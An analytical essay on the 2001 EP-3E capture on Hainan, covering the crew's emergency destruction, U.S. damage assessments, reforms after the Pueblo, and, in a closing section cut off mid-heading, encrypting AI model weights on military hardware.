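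Even if the plane had been about to ditch, keeping the satchels would have gained little. They would have ended up on the seabed either way, and other people were already using the hatch. The best reason to stop was that everyone needed to strap in before hitting the water.

### Destroying the radios too early

Some of the destruction made the emergency harder to manage. Just after the collision, the secure communications operator repeatedly tried to send the words "going down" over a satellite network. Nobody received the message, and the crew then destroyed equipment the operator needed to keep trying. The navigator made distress calls over a second satellite network, which carried voice, and two American centres heard at least one of her calls.

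Then someone cut the power to the voice radio, which erased the frequencies stored in its memory. The crew had also destroyed the radio's keys and the papers listing the frequencies. From then until after the landing, the crew had no secure contact with its own side.

The senior evaluator was able to restore the link on the ground because he remembered the frequency and because, by luck, nobody had zeroized the radio's encryption device, which still held its key. If the crew had erased that key too, they would probably have had no copy to load and could not have restored the link. They sent a last message and then zeroized the device.

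The loss of contact lasted at most 28 minutes, from the distress call to the report at 0141. Its effect is hard to judge, because commanders on the ground could have done little to help fly the plane but might have been able to ask what was still aboard while there was time to throw it out.

Cutting the power also trapped the tape of Chinese naval radio traffic in its digital recorder, which locked when it lost power. If someone had ejected the tape first, the crew could have thrown it out of the hatch with the others.

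The plane's ordinary radios still worked, but the flight crew never called Lingshui on a frequency the airfield was known to use. They called on 243 MHz, the emergency frequency American military pilots train with, while the airfield used 128.5 MHz. The COMINT operators knew the airfield's frequency, but nobody on the flight deck asked them for it. Osborn later suggested that the controllers did not answer because they had no time to get permission through their chain of command, which may also have contributed.

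### On the ground

Between 20 and 24 Chinese military personnel gathered around the plane after it landed. According to the U.S. Navy and NSA report, six to eight of them carried bolt-action weapons, while Osborn remembered AK-47s. None aimed at the crew, but they signalled Osborn to cut the power. In Frontline's *interviews*, he recalled shutting the engines down one at a time so the crew could keep talking to its own side. American diplomats quoted in Fox News' *Navy Plane Pilot* said soldiers shouted through megaphones while the crew scrambled to destroy material.

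By then the crew could not jettison anything. They tore up loose papers and tapes by hand, including some cryptographic keys, and scattered the pieces around the cabin. They had also zeroized the cipher devices still aboard. The separate Navy inquiry found that the crew had hidden some classified material on the plane, which was unlikely to help once China controlled the aircraft.

The satchels were still in the cabinet. The COMINT evaluator did not tell Osborn or the senior evaluator about them, and neither did several others who knew that a great deal of secret material remained. Osborn and the senior evaluator assumed the destruction was complete and did not ask, and nobody searched the cabin. Osborn left the aircraft believing that only scraps of paper and wrecked equipment remained.

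The cabin looked destroyed. "We had screwed up the inside of that plane as much as we could," the anonymous crew member told The Intercept. Osborn told Frontline that the crew had done "a great job", because the plane was a mess inside and out. The Pueblo's men had also judged their work by how badly damaged the equipment looked. Both crews would have done better to check where the most important items were.

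The investigators noted that Osborn did not ask for instructions once he had a secure link again, and that he ended the call before senior commanders could join. Osborn said there had not been time. The timing gives him some support. The crew restored the link by 0141, and the engines ran for only about ten minutes after the plane parked, so the call cannot have lasted long. The crew still had until about 0200 to search the cabin. With the soldiers outside and only a hatchet, it could not have destroyed everything it found, but it could have torn up more of the papers and attacked the hard drives.

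### Whether there was enough time

Navy and NSA investigators concluded that the crew had enough time to jettison all the sensitive material. They rated the crew's overall performance in protecting that material as "poor" and blamed the losses mainly on a lack of training. They attributed whatever went well to the common sense of a few people.

The separate Navy inquiry, by contrast, found no fault with the crew, according to CBS News. The Navy concluded that they were probably still in shock and had "very little time prior to landing". It also called the crew fully qualified, which is hard to reconcile with eight people having no training in emergency destruction. In March 2003 Admiral William Fallon, the Navy's second-ranking officer, reviewed the findings and recommended no disciplinary action.

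The two inquiries differ partly because one team was trying to learn how the secrets could have been saved, while Fallon had to decide whether to punish anyone. But they also disagree about the time, and the Navy and NSA have the better case. The most sensitive items were two portable computers and some paper, part of it already in satchels. Carrying the satchels to the hatch would probably have taken only slightly longer than putting them in a cabinet. The senior evaluator threw out nearly all the keys, even after the box had burst. The crew could not have thrown out the installed equipment, but most of it contained nothing particularly sensitive.

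This conclusion depends on hindsight. Nobody in the cabin knew that the plane would stay in the air for 29 minutes. They had just fallen thousands of feet upside down, most of them without a window, and the aircraft could have broken up at any moment. Osborn told Station HYPO's interviewer that when workers later removed a length of antenna wire from the tail, the left elevator, one of the surfaces that control the plane's pitch, fell to the ground because only the wire had been holding it on. Standing at an open hatch in such a plane was dangerous, and the squadron's plan put the crew's safety ahead of emergency destruction.

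The investigators accepted that everyone aboard was in some degree of shock, but argued that repeated drills exist to guide people in that state. The crew's behaviour supports this argument. In the same noise and danger, they prepared to bail out largely as they should have, because they had rehearsed it many times, but did much worse at destroying classified material, which they had not rehearsed.

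The senior evaluator, the officer best placed to direct the destruction, probably worked harder at it than anyone else. He decided there was no time to fetch the written plan, and because he swung the hatchet and threw things out of the hatch himself, he did not know what the COMINT operators were doing. If he had handed the hatchet to someone else and walked through the cabin, he might have found the satchels while the plane was still over the sea. It was his first deployment in that job, and Osborn's first as mission commander. The investigators also blamed the organisations behind the crew for "systemic complacency", because they had sent it out without proper training, tools or instructions.

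Some critics thought Osborn should not have landed in China. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, said in 2014 that Osborn should have ditched or gone anywhere else. He later told The Intercept that he hesitated to second-guess the pilot but thought Vietnam, about 180 miles from the collision, would have been better. Osborn replied that ditching would have killed everyone, because he had no flaps to slow the plane and it was 30,000 pounds (14 tonnes) too heavy for a normal landing. He did not think the plane would hold together long enough to reach a more distant airfield.

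The investigators agreed that the plane was unlikely to survive a ditching, and they praised Osborn's flying. If they were also right about how much time the crew had, the crew could have thrown the sensitive papers and computers into the sea and still landed on Hainan, saving their own lives and protecting most of the plane's secrets.

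## What China gained from the EP-3 and what limited the damage

China had the EP-3E for about three months before Lockheed Martin technicians took it apart and flew the pieces home. In that time Chinese engineers could study whatever the crew had not thrown into the sea, including all the plane's cipher machines, a few of its keys and its two most sensitive computers.

U.S. Navy and NSA investigators rated the damage on a three-step scale.

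| Rating | Damage | Can the United States recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Little or none | Yes, with a normal level of effort |
| Medium | Significant | Yes, with concerted effort |
| High | Grave | No |

They rated the COMSEC losses low. They rated the SIGINT losses medium for tactical collection, which is done by planes, ships and other mobile units, and low for the overall American SIGINT effort against China.

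The scale measures how hard it would be for the United States to recover, not how much China learned. The investigators called their ratings worst-case because they assumed China would exploit everything it found. But they rated only what China itself could gain, and warned that the damage could grow if China shared the material with other countries.

### Keys and cipher machines

The crew had jettisoned about 95 per cent of the keys and codebooks and zeroized the 16 cipher devices that stayed aboard. Eight of these were KY-58s, which encrypt voice radio. Zeroizing overwrote the memory holding each device's 128-bit key with ones and zeros several times, and the investigators considered it completely effective.

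The cipher machines had little value to China without their keys. The United States had already lost machines of every type aboard, though not directly to China, and parts of the KG-84 had turned up on internet auction sites. The plane also carried no maintenance manuals, which had been among the worst losses from the Pueblo. According to *The equipment aboard an EP-3E electronic surveillance plane* (2017), it is unclear whether China removed the cipher machines before returning the plane. This makes little difference, because the recovery team concluded that Chinese engineers had at least examined them.

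China also learned nothing about ciphers from the crew. According to the investigators, the questioners wanted admissions of guilt for the collision and did not challenge even unbelievable answers. Osborn, however, told The Intercept that the Chinese had threatened to imprison the crew indefinitely unless he let them question the reconnaissance team. By both accounts, the crew gave away nothing important. North Korea, by contrast, held the Pueblo's technicians for 11 months and had the repair manuals at hand when questioning them.

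Meanwhile, NSA staff contacted colleagues in Okinawa, where the flight had begun, to work out what the plane was carrying. On 1 April they told the authorities in charge of each network to replace the affected keys, and sent new ones by radio where they could. Within 15 hours of the landing, all but one of the keys had been replaced. In 1968 the Navy had needed about five weeks to replace some of the Pueblo's tactical codes.

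Replacing the cryptographic keys probably did more to limit the damage than throwing them out of the hatch. Much of the key material aboard was for dates after the flight and would have been useless to China once the networks had new keys. Jettisoning the keys mainly protected messages that units had already sent with them or would send with them in the next few hours.

### The GPS key

The compromised keys belonged to networks in the Pacific, except for the worldwide key for GPS, the American satellite navigation system. About 250,000 users held the GPS key, including some foreign partners. Military receivers used it to check that navigation data was genuine, so an enemy with the key might have been able to feed them false data.

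U.S. Space Command, which controlled the GPS key, had never before replaced it everywhere at once, but finished doing so by 12 April, 11 days after the landing. Nobody noticed any GPS anomalies during that time, so China probably did not use the key, if it had it at all. The investigators listed 16 keys and codebooks that the crew had torn up and left behind, but labelled none of them as a GPS key. They did not explain in what form the GPS key might have survived.

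### What the torn key tape could still open

Many of the keys the crew tore up were on punched paper tape, and American experts showed that they could piece together tape torn this way. When the plane came back, some of the torn key material was missing, so China had evidently kept it.

Thirteen of the 16 items were for 31 March, 1 April or both. The flight had left Okinawa on the evening of 31 March, Greenwich time, and so needed keys for both dates. The other three were a code for the whole of April and two voice keys that the investigators listed by segment number instead of date.

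China had the necessary encryption machines and a device for reading key tape into them. If it had also recorded the encrypted traffic and could reassemble the tape, it could have read messages that Pacific units sent using the tape's keys on 31 March and 1 April, but no later ones.

NSA asked the authorities that ran the Pacific networks what they had sent. The two days fell on a weekend, and traffic had been light. The messages at risk were low-level tactical reports that quickly lose their value, and the investigators thought they would be of little use to China. Officials had failed to make this check for the Pueblo's expired keys while the files still existed.

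The investigators thought China's greatest potential COMSEC gain was learning from the design of American keys and cipher devices, which had high-quality randomness and strong fail-safe features. Chinese engineers who understood these features could build something similar. That might hurt American SIGINT by making Chinese messages harder for NSA to read.

### The software and the papers

The laptop that the crew had stowed in the galley held MARTES, a set of NSA tools for collecting, analysing and processing signals. China got the programs in a form it could run, along with their source code, tutorials, help files and sample signals for practice, some of them real intercepts. Chinese engineers could therefore adapt and extend the software as well as run it. Some of the tools were for use against Chinese systems.

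The version aboard showed what American analysts could do as of early 1999. The mission did not require such in-depth tools, and nobody on the plane needed the source code.

The portable processor, which the crew had thrown to the floor, could decode 40 types of signal that carry data and orders between radars, missile batteries, fighter aircraft and control centres. It held detailed notes on 29 of them. The United States knew of only two that China used, so much of the processor's value to China may have been in what it revealed about other countries' signals. China could try to read those signals, or warn friendly governments that the Americans were reading them.

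The papers showed that the United States could pick up signals from Chinese submarines, work out where they came from and match them to particular vessels. They also showed that it already had data on an advanced communications system that China was still developing. Learning this might lead China to tighten security at its defence institutes. A collection manual on a computer disk listed gaps in American knowledge of foreign radars, which a rival could use to design deceptions.

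Early commentators worried more about the hardware. In The Christian Science Monitor's *The technology at stake on grounded US plane*, a former military intelligence officer expected Chinese technicians to learn important things by reverse engineering the receivers and radars. Investigators later found that most of the installed equipment contained nothing particularly sensitive. This was partly luck, because the plane was two weeks away from a major upgrade, Osborn told The Intercept. Kan and colleagues reported a better guess, that China would benefit mainly by learning what the Americans were targeting and how successfully, which would help it prepare countermeasures.

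The main ratings were as follows.

| Material | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and cipher machines | Low | The machines are useless without keys, and the United States replaced these quickly |
| Signal-analysis laptop | Medium | It held source code and tools for Chinese signals, but nothing that would help China break American ciphers |
| Portable processor | Medium | It showed how the Americans decoded weapon-control signals |
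| COMINT papers | Medium | They revealed targets and methods, but not those of national systems such as satellites |
| Radar data | Medium | It showed what the Americans knew about foreign radars and what they did not |
| COMINT supervisor's laptop | Low | The crew had badly damaged the drive |
| Installed COMINT receivers | Low | They were old and simple |

The rating for SIGINT as a whole was low because reconnaissance planes were only one source of intelligence on China, and the losses did not expose the methods of American satellites, clandestine collection or allied services. Still, "little or no damage" is an odd description of a system with one significantly damaged part. The medium rating is more informative because it describes the part that China saw.

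The investigators expected NSA to recover because it had done so before. When China last changed its military call signs and frequencies nationwide, over two years in the early 1980s, NSA needed several months to start following them again. A smaller change ended in February 2001, and NSA had almost completely worked it out by July. The investigators thought that if China changed its radar settings, NSA would probably catch up within days. A new call-sign system for the whole military could take several months to a few years to work out fully, so American analysts might have an incomplete picture for years.

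### Did China copy the drives?

Nobody on the American side saw what Chinese engineers did with the computers, so the investigators inferred it from the condition of the returned machines and from tests at the Aberdeen Test Center, where dropping and stamping on similar computers had left their data recoverable.

The staff built copies of the floor, chairs and tabletops the crew had used, then filmed the blows and measured their force. They left the laptops on with a user logged in for five minutes beforehand, and put in fresh drives between stages to find out which blows did the most damage.

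The tests were small, and the staff did not try to reproduce how the crew had kicked the processor between drops. In place of the COMINT supervisor's laptop, they used a slightly different model with extra screws that made the drive less likely to come loose. The investigators therefore relied mainly on the returned computers and used the tests as supporting evidence.

The processor's drive looked fine from the outside, but its platters, the spinning discs that store the data, were destroyed. The signal-analysis laptop had no visible damage, yet its drives had shattered. A radar laptop that the crew had hit with the hatchet came back without its drive, which the searchers found elsewhere on the plane. NSA experts decided that this drive had probably survived the crew's attack too, and that someone had destroyed it later.

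The tests had not damaged the processor's drives, so neither the crew's treatment of them nor a rough journey home could easily explain the broken platters. China had controlled the computers between the crew's treatment and the journey, and the investigators concluded that it had copied the drives and then shattered them.

There is strong evidence that China broke the drives. That China copied the software first is an inference, since nobody found a copy, but it is hard to see why anyone would destroy a rival's intelligence software without reading it. China may have broken the drives to hide what its engineers had read.

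Other evidence also points to a thorough search. Two circuit boards that the processor needed to decode weapon-control signals were missing, as was the tape of Chinese naval radio traffic. Some equipment had obviously been taken out of its rack, and one piece had been put back upside down. Signs of tampering on some computer boards and chips were visible only under a microscope.

The investigators were less sure about the COMINT supervisor's laptop, which held NSA directives and pages from the agency's internal website. They wrote that recovery of its data was very unlikely but that they could not rule it out, and they counted the contents as a possible loss.

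### Equipment designed to be lost

The investigators attributed the different outcomes for cipher machines and SIGINT material to different assumptions. NSA expected to lose some of its cipher machines, as it had with the KW-7, and designed them accordingly. The rule for SIGINT material was "no compromise," which meant people had to protect it at all times and destroy it if they were about to lose it. If they failed to destroy it, the material had no other protection.

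The zeroized cipher machines and the signal-analysis laptop all reached the airfield in working order, and Chinese engineers had months to examine them. The cipher machines were of little use without keys, but the laptop held everything needed to run its signal-analysis software. The investigators named encryption as a promising way to protect laptops in future, which implies that this laptop's drives were not encrypted.

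They thought the rule dated from a time when SIGINT capabilities were in hardware and on paper. Smashing the right parts of a receiver destroys its capabilities. But a captor needs only one readable copy of software, as with an AI system's model weights, and a broken laptop may still contain one.

They also blamed poor control over what went onto the plane. Nobody had removed unnecessary files from the software before sending it out. The source code and tasking papers contained the names of several dozen people who worked for NSA or the naval unit at Misawa. Leaving this material off the plane would have protected it no matter how badly the destruction went.

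The diagnosis seems right for the computers, but it is only partly right for the rest. Encryption could not have protected the loose papers. The United States can protect a secret it cannot replace, such as its ability to track Chinese submarines, only by encrypting it or not carrying it.

### Whether China gained more than the report found

The investigators finished their report in July 2001, three months after the landing and weeks after the plane came home. By then NSA had seen no change in the communications of China or any other country that it could link to the loss. This was reassuring but not strong evidence, because a military needs time to redesign its communications. The investigators said it might take several years to judge how China was using what it had learned. Even then it would be hard to separate the effects of the capture from upgrades that China was already planning.

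The investigators also did not know everything that had been aboard. Some classified items were discovered only when the plane returned, and nobody could fully reconstruct what had been on the computers. A worst-case rating cannot cover material they did not know about. According to CBS News, the separate Navy inquiry, released in 2003, found it "highly probable" that China had obtained classified material but did not assess the damage.

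Two outside experts who spoke to The Intercept in 2017 thought the losses were limited. Jason Healey, a former Air Force signals intelligence officer, doubted that China had learned much new about what such planes collected. Jeffrey Richelson, a historian of intelligence, agreed, but said the main question was whether China had changed its communications after the report was written.

Healey was more worried about the missing tape. He said that if it held both encrypted and decrypted messages, it could give Chinese cryptographers hints about how the Americans broke their ciphers. But the investigators described the recording as partly enciphered and partly unenciphered, which may mean only that the Chinese Navy had sent some of its traffic unencrypted. In that case, the tape revealed nothing about codebreaking.

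The journalist Seymour Hersh made the most serious later claim in a 2010 New Yorker article, which The Intercept summarises. He wrote that the United States did not realise how much it had lost until late 2008. Shortly after Barack Obama's election, according to Hersh, NSA picked up a barrage of American communications that China had intercepted, including details of planned naval movements. He wrote that American officials believed China wanted them to notice, to boast that it could read American messages. The Intercept points out that Hersh did not explain why anyone connected this with the EP-3E.

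China may well have been reading some American messages in 2008, but the EP-3E capture is an unlikely explanation. The keys China captured in 2001 could not decrypt messages sent seven years later. The plane also did not give China its first chance to study these types of encryption machine, since the United States had already lost all of them elsewhere and China had been trying hard to get them. For the capture to have mattered, Chinese engineers would have needed either current keys from another source or a weakness in the machines that let them read messages without the key. China might also have read the messages by means unrelated to the plane, such as breaking into computers or listening to unencrypted radio.

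The investigators' findings make the first possibility unlikely. They judged that the captured signal-processing software would not help China break American ciphers, and they expected China to copy the design of the cipher machines rather than defeat it. But in July 2001 they could not know what years of study might reveal.

The second possibility recalls John Walker. The low rating for the EP-3E's cipher machines, like NSA's ratings after the Pueblo's capture, is based on the assumption that nobody is selling the keys. Nothing in the public record shows that China had a source like Walker, but the investigators could not have found out by examining the aircraft.

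## What was reformed after each capture

The investigators who boarded the EP-3E in 2001 found three faults that others had found in the Pueblo case: too much classified material, no drills and poor destruction tools. Several US bodies had investigated the Pueblo's loss in 1969, made recommendations and started some useful work. But their recommendations were not orders, and even an order would not show that crews followed it.

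### The Pueblo inquiries

The Navy's court of inquiry opened on 20 January 1969. It could establish facts and recommend charges but could not punish anyone. According to the State Department, it recommended trying Bucher on five charges, three of which concerned classified material: failing to train his crew to destroy it, failing to destroy it, and letting it fall into enemy hands. It also recommended reprimands for two higher-ranking officers who had not anticipated the emergency.

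John Chafee, the Secretary of the Navy, dismissed all the charges on 6 May. He made no judgment about guilt, but said that the ship's officers had "suffered enough". In his statement, reproduced in NSA's internal history, he argued that every level of command had relied on the assumption that nobody would seize a ship on the high seas in peacetime. The dismissal was probably fair to Bucher and Harris, but it also meant that the Navy closed its investigation without holding anyone responsible for the missing drills.

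In February, before Congress held its hearings, NSA's chief lawyer had similarly advised the Navy not to admit that anyone was at fault, and to say that it had made logical assumptions based on a long history of international practice. NSA's director had warned his staff that people were looking for a scapegoat and might choose the agency. International practice explains why nobody expected an attack, but it doesn't explain why the keys for November were still in the safe in January.

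Congress focused on the commanders ashore. The House Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the U.S.S. Pueblo and EC-121 plane incidents* (1969) also covered a Navy surveillance plane that North Korea shot down in April 1969 with 31 men aboard. Its main conclusion was that the military had so many layers of command, and such unclear guidelines, that it could not respond properly to an emergency. The subcommittee said its inquiry had been too narrow to propose a solution. Fixing the command problem would not have reduced the amount of paper the Pueblo's crew had to destroy or replaced the ship's small incinerator.

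NSA came closer to the practical causes in its damage assessment, which ended with seven observations, most of them about what the ship had been carrying. Many offices had independently sent the Pueblo technical material, each interpreting the mission's needs generously, so the ship had multiple copies of some documents. Intelligence reports described sources and methods as well as results. The ship also kept old message files unrelated to its patrol. NSA considered the excess equipment and keys the most important factor in the cipher losses.

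NSA did not attach instructions to these observations, but in February 1969 it told the Pentagon that it had begun to review the SIGINT documents held by every mobile unit, to limit each to what its mission absolutely required. This was the right reform for the Pueblo, because if one office had approved everything that went aboard, it could have removed the duplicates and the reports on distant countries before the ship left Japan. However, a review of inventories would not have caught the technicians' private notebooks or the waste paper, which were not on any inventory.

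In June 1969, the damage assessment group of the US Intelligence Board, which brought together the heads of the intelligence agencies, recommended new procedures to reduce the sensitive material held in exposed places, ensure that crews could destroy it, and train crews to endure detention. By September, a second group had decided that the board's general directive on exposed areas needed no change. It agreed unanimously that people had not followed the directive strictly, and called for tighter controls.

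This diagnosis explained the expired keys well, since the Navy already had a clear rule about when to destroy them, but it explained the problem with the tools poorly. Even if the crew had followed every rule, they could not have burned hundreds of thick documents in an hour.

NSA also set up a group to learn from the losses of the Pueblo and the plane. NSA's *Lessons Learned* (1969), the minutes of the group's second meeting, records that nobody presented the papers requested at the first. The main reason seemed to be that the authors had no logical approach to writing them. Although one unproductive meeting proves little, this one took place 16 months after the Pueblo's capture.

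### Why better destruction devices did not arrive

In a lecture written in 1981, Boak told NSA staff that each disaster seemed to prompt a brief burst of work on emergency destruction. After the Pueblo, NSA engineers built some boxes that burned their contents while containing the heat and flames, and did some research on safes that would destroy their contents. Such a safe outside the Pueblo's wardroom could have destroyed the keys without anyone standing on deck under fire.

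NSA's work on emergency destruction nearly stopped after the agency rejected a contractor's proposal. The contractor complained to NSA's director, senior Pentagon officials and members of Congress. NSA and the Pentagon then decided that destroying ordinary classified documents was not NSA's job, and restricted the agency to techniques for destroying cipher equipment.

No other agency was prepared to take over the rest. The Pentagon had a small agency for physical security equipment, but Boak thought it had few practical ideas. In 1976 the Pentagon abolished that agency and made the Navy responsible for research on destruction methods. Five years later, Boak reported that the Navy had too little money and too few people for the job and was progressing very slowly.

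NSA's own project for destroying cipher machines, LOPPER, was tested successfully. Engineers placed tiny explosive charges at critical points on a circuit board, and an operator could set them off by applying an external voltage. NSA first intended LOPPER for VINSON, a family of voice encryption devices that includes the KY-58s later carried on the EP-3E. But the charges would have raised the cost and might have delayed the programme, so NSA stopped work on LOPPER.

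Boak partly blamed NSA's own message to its customers. Since 1950 it had told them that the key was what mattered, so they saw little reason to pay for protecting the hardware. Supporters of LOPPER then proposed a small batch of boards for high-risk posts, but this was too expensive. By Boak's rule of thumb, the unit cost fell by 15 to 20 per cent each time the quantity doubled, so a board from a run of 100 would cost about three to five times as much as one from a run of 12,800, which is seven doublings larger.

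The 2001 capture suggests that dropping LOPPER did little harm to American ciphers. The EP-3E's crew protected its KY-58s simply by erasing their keys. A device like LOPPER would have been much more useful in the plane's SIGINT computers, which held secrets that changing a key could not protect.

Meanwhile, most American posts with cipher machines still relied on Second World War technology to destroy them, mainly chemicals that burn hot enough to melt metal. During the first crisis of the Iranian revolution, about 65 machines were at risk. Some staff destroyed everything, but those at one site had to leave two types of machine running with their keys loaded.

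The most successful destruction was at an Army communications centre in Tehran, which also stored the incendiary devices for the whole area. The staff piled their cipher material in a shed, covered it with about 300 devices, lit them and left. Observers several miles away reported flames hundreds of feet high. The method worked because the centre had an unusually large number of devices and the staff could walk away from the fire, which a crew at sea or in the air cannot do.

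NSA also lost confidence in throwing equipment overboard. Submersibles could reach greater depths, and the agency found "to our astonishment" that some of its electronic cipher machines from the 1950s and 1960s floated.

### The rules in force by 2001

Several sets of rules covered emergency destruction aboard the EP-3E. An intelligence community directive required an aircrew that expected to land in unfriendly territory to destroy its most sensitive intelligence material immediately. It also required rehearsals, but U.S. Navy and NSA investigators found its wording ambiguous about when to hold them. Navy directives required units to have emergency action plans, but no current Navy publication explained how to carry out the destruction.

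The squadron's plan ordered destruction before a landing in hostile territory or a ditching in water less than 6,000 feet (1,830 metres) deep. The Pueblo's technicians had believed that they needed water at least 100 fathoms, or 600 feet, deep to throw material overboard. The two rules covered slightly different situations, but the tenfold increase is consistent with the Navy having taken the improvement in submersibles seriously. The investigators still had to recommend national guidance on jettisoning classified material.

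NSA rules also limited the COMINT material on each flight to what applied to the mission. Someone had to review the material for relevance, and ground staff had to list it before loading and keep a copy of the list. The EP-3E nevertheless carried working papers on Russia, North Korea, India and the Persian Gulf on its mission to monitor China. The ground staff in Okinawa had a list, but it was incomplete and nobody had verified it.

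By 2001, the 1969 advice to carry only essential material had at least partly become an order, but the EP-3 crew had not followed it. The advice to hold drills had also become a squadron rule, which the crew had not followed either. The investigators judged the training that crew members did receive to be half-hearted and its scenarios unrealistic.

### The 2001 recommendations

The EP-3 investigators made 62 recommendations and suggested an organisation to carry out each one. The first was to carry only what the mission needed and to prefer electronic files to paper. Carrying less would have kept the papers on other countries off the plane. Using electronic files would have left the crew less paper to tear up, but the plane's two most sensitive computers survived the emergency intact, so moving more secrets onto computers would have made things worse unless the computers were better protected.

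Other recommendations removed particular items from what the crew carried:

- **Source code.** China would still have received working signal-analysis software, but adapting it would have been much harder.
- **Names.** Without them in the software and papers, China would not have learned the identities of several dozen people who worked in American SIGINT.
- **Decoders for American signals.** The portable processor could handle data links used by two types of American drone and an American missile. The investigators wanted this removed, since a plane watching China had no obvious need for it.
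- **Surplus keys.** Limiting the keys to a mission's dates and area would have left the crew with days of material to destroy, not weeks.

The investigators also wanted crews to load keys from an electronic device and leave the paper tape at base. On the EP-3E, this would have avoided both the burst key box and the torn tape. An electronic device puts many keys in one place, so a crew that forgot to erase it would expose them all. But this crew zeroized all 16 cipher devices left on the plane, so it would probably have erased this device too.

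None of the report's 62 numbered recommendations calls for encryption, although the report says several intelligence agencies were already using encryption or rapid disk overwriting on a limited scale. The closest recommendation is for NSA to develop "safeguard capabilities" for SIGINT equipment with industry and other agencies, which is so vague that an agency could claim success without protecting any laptops. An encrypted drive could have protected the signal-analysis software on the laptop that the crew left undamaged in the galley, provided that the computer was locked and its key was out of China's reach.

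The investigators proposed marking where to strike drives that crews would still have to destroy by hand. This might have kept the operators from hitting the wrong part of the radar laptops with their hatchet. A better idea was to replace the key lock on the portable processor with a quick-release bolt. The crew could then have pulled out the drive and thrown it from the hatch, which would have been more reliable than striking it. The investigators also asked for shredders and enough proper tools on every mission aircraft.

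**Copies and inventories ashore.** The investigators wanted a detailed list of every classified page and file on each flight, and an exact copy of all electronic media stored at the base. These would not have protected anything from China, but they would have let the damage assessors start on the first day with the complete contents of the computers. Instead, the assessors did not learn of some classified items until the plane was returned. In the Pueblo's case, a reliable record ashore of which keys had been destroyed would have shown that the November keys were still outstanding.

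The report recommended training everyone on a crew, including those from other commands, through classroom lessons and drills in flight. Each drill would have a time limit and combine destruction with a second emergency, such as a fire or a ditching. Crew members would practise talking to each other while wearing helmets, and the briefing before each flight would name the people in charge of destruction. If the EP-3E's crew had done this, the officer who put the satchels in a cabinet would have known whom to ask first. The two units were based on opposite sides of the Pacific, so training together would require flying hours and travel money. The investigators told higher commands to find these resources if the units could not.

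They also wanted each destruction plan to list the radios a crew should keep until it no longer needed them. Such a list would probably have prevented most of the EP-3E's break in secure contact. Boak had described the ideal solution 20 years earlier as a button that would destroy a cipher machine at the last moment, so that its users could communicate until then. Without such a button, a crew that keeps a radio working must also keep its key, and may run out of time to destroy them, as the staff at the site in Iran did.

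Other recommendations covered the landing itself. Under an agreement with Russia, American aircrews carried a card for emergency landings there, with radio frequencies, call signs, standard phrases and a checklist in Russian. The United States had no such agreement with China, so the investigators proposed exploring one. They also asked commanders to tell crews what to do after a forced landing in any country near their route. A similar card for China would have given Osborn's crew a frequency on which to call the airfield, and written guidance might have prompted them to search the cabin before they left.

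By my count of the suggested assignments, 26 of the 62 recommendations went wholly or partly to the units that flew the missions.

 The report blamed the organisations above those units for complacency, so it is surprising how much of the remedy it left to the squadrons.

### Which reforms lasted

| Problem on the Pueblo | Response after the capture | Situation on the EP-3E |
|---|---|---|
| Too many classified papers | NSA began reviewing what mobile units carried | The crew carried papers on unrelated countries, despite a rule requiring a review |
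| No destruction drills | An Intelligence Board group called for tighter enforcement of existing rules | The squadron required drills, but this crew held none before or during its deployment |
| Poor destruction tools | The Pentagon gave the research to the Navy in 1976 | The crew had a dull hatchet and no shredder |
| Personal records that helped interrogators | NSA noted the problem in its damage assessment | The crew carried extensive information about personnel |

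The protection of keys had improved much more. None of the dated keys left on the EP-3E was older than the day before the collision, whereas the Pueblo had carried two-month-old keys.

Most of the improvement came from changes that did not depend on what a frightened crew remembered to do. Engineers had built erasure into the machines, and specialists ashore replaced nearly all the keys within hours. Drills and limits on paper documents improved less, probably in large part because each new crew and its commanders had to repeat the same dull work before every deployment, usually with no sign that it would ever matter. The inquiries of 1969 deserve only some of the credit for the better machines, since NSA would have replaced the KW-7 eventually even if North Korea had never seized the Pueblo.

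Warnings to aircraft may also have improved. The plane North Korea shot down in 1969 belonged to VQ-1, the squadron that later flew the EP-3E. Mobley writes that investigators could not tell whether the crew had received the warnings sent to them, because Navy planes lacked equipment that acknowledged messages automatically. A naval board recommended installing such equipment. In 2001 the EP-3E acknowledged a warning about Chinese fighters by secure satellite 14 minutes before the collision. The link worked, but this does not show that the Navy had adopted the board's recommendation.

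The government was slower to learn how to investigate a loss. Boak had told his staff that first impressions of the damage were usually wrong, and that assessors needed patience and good access to witnesses. Yet in 2001 the Navy and NSA did not set up their assessment team until 27 April, 26 days after the landing. The team recommended that the Pentagon appoint future teams within 48 hours, allow enough time for interviews, and write a guide to assessing damage.

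Two captures cannot show how every crew behaved in the years between them. The 2001 team visited units that flew other SIGINT aircraft and found that their written procedures were generally similar to the EP-3E's. It concluded that, if the plans suited the equipment, successful destruction would depend on training and drills. The similar procedures are not reassuring, because the EP-3E's squadron also had a plan and signed forms.

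The team feared that attention would fade again, and its last recommendation was to carry out and track the other 61. In July 2001 it wrote that some were already complete or under way, but it did not identify them. An inspector could confirm that a unit had changed only by comparing a plane's contents with its inventory before take-off and then watching the crew run a drill in the air.

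## Keeping the key apart from an AI model on a captured machine

The EP-3E's cipher machines were of little use to China without their keys, but its signal-analysis laptop could be used without one. An AI model on a drone, military vehicle or field computer is normally as exposed as the laptop's software, because anyone who copies the model file from the drive can run it. Designers can make the model more like the cipher machines by encrypting the file and keeping the key out of a captor's reach.

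### What is in the file

An AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers it learned in training. A tiny part of a model might take two inputs, multiply each by a weight, add the results and pass on the total, or zero if the total is negative. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.9 and weights of 1.5 and −0.5, the total is 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15, so it passes on zero. If the second weight were 0.5, it would pass on 0.75. A model that finds trucks in a camera picture does millions of these sums, and everything it learned about trucks is in the weights.

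A captor also needs the program that combines the weights in the right order, much as a Soviet technician with a key list needed the KW-7's circuits. That program is often public. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that Russia builds its military and government applications on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. These include the Western models Llama and Mistral and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. Anyone who captures an adapted version of one of these models could already download the original, so they gain only what the adaptation added.

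Weights are also quick to copy. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, so a drive that reads one gigabyte a second can deliver it in 16 seconds. The captor can then run the model, retrain it, or test what it fails to recognise. Testing may be the most useful to an army the drones are targeting, because it can try camouflage on the copy without risking a vehicle.

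### What captured drones have revealed

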